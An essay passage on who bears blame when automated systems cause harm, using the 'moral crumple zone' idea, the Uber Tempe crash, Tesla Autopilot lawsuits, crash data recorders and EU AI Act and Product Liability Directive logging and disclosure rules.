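The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern she saw in accidents with automated systems, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The person nearest the system takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

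Vasquez comes closest to this description. Prosecutors criminally charged only her, not Uber, which had designed the software and her job. The NTSB found that people are very bad at watching for rare automation failures and become more complacent as the automation improves. Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. It had also given Vasquez an award for her performance a few months before the crash.

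But Vasquez did have control. An attentive operator would have had time to react, and the NTSB found that she knew the system and was not tired. It seems fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's complaint that the legal process concentrated on her is more convincing, because several of Uber's decisions had also made the death more likely.

The other cases don't fit this pattern well. The Miami jury assigned McGee most of the fault, but he had his foot on the accelerator and wasn't looking, and the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. At UBS, some of the people who resigned were at the top of the bank, far from whoever had received the warning. In San Francisco, the taxi had no driver to blame.

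To identify a moral crumple zone, we need to know who got the blame and how much that person could have done. Establishing how much they could have done requires the same evidence as judging blame fairly.

### Records in cars

The NTSB could describe the Tempe crash in tenths of a second largely because Uber had equipped the test car to record almost everything and handed over the data. Volvo's built-in recorders in the same car covered only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact.

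New cars sold in the EU since July 2024 must have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking from just before a crash. US rules specify what a recorder must store if a car has one. A rule adopted in 2024 lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds in future models. A five-second recording would not have covered the moment when Uber's car first detected Herzberg.

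Data from a car's recorder can decide a case. In *Djemil v. Tesla Inc* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, a driver insisted that he had pressed the brake and that his car had accelerated by itself. The plaintiffs also offered an expert's statistics indicating that Teslas accelerate unexpectedly more often than other cars. Tesla relied on testimony from another of the plaintiffs' experts, who had analysed the car's recorder. The court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) ended the case without a trial, despite the driver's account and the statistics.

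A record helps an injured person only if they can obtain it. Electrek, a trade site very critical of Tesla's conduct in the *Benavides* case, reported that an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. The judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

### Logging and disclosure duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let those people understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it.

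Under the Act the EU adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties may therefore not yet bind an organisation whose system causes harm in December 2026.

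They also don't cover much of this subject. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, so a bank could run the example alert system without these logs. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software as well as physical goods. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so courts will not decide many cases under it for some time. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

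The court must also presume that a defect caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. They determine who loses when evidence is missing, but don't measure how much anyone contributed to the harm.

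Under the Directive, a third party's fault doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. If a case like *Benavides* arose under these rules and the court found the car defective, the manufacturer would owe the victims the full compensation, although national law might let it recover part of that from the driver. On the Miami jury's figures, the manufacturer would owe $129 million instead of $42.6 million, before any punitive damages.

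### What the logs leave out

The Tempe crash produced some of the best records of any such event, but people still disagreed about what Vasquez was looking at. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log contradicted her claim about the tablet, and a video service's records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that this phone was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee. The camera recorded the direction of her eyes but not the screen.

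She was not watching the road in either account. But if she was reading messages from work, Uber may have helped to distract her, and that would affect how we judge the company.

Video can also mislead about what a person could see. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour as the crash found that people could see considerably better there than the recording from the front of the car implied. Herzberg appears in that recording only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have stopped in time. Relying on the video alone would therefore have understated Vasquez's responsibility.

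Records of actions have a similar limit. After a Tesla crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Investigators can't tell from a pedal's position whether a driver meant to speed up or mistook the accelerator for the brake, and the two call for very different judgements.

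What a person believed is the hardest thing to reconstruct. No recorder could show whether McGee expected his car to brake for him, so jurors had to judge from what he said and how Tesla had promoted Autopilot. Even the AI Act's most detailed logging rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, requires a record of who checked a match but not of what that person saw or why they accepted it.
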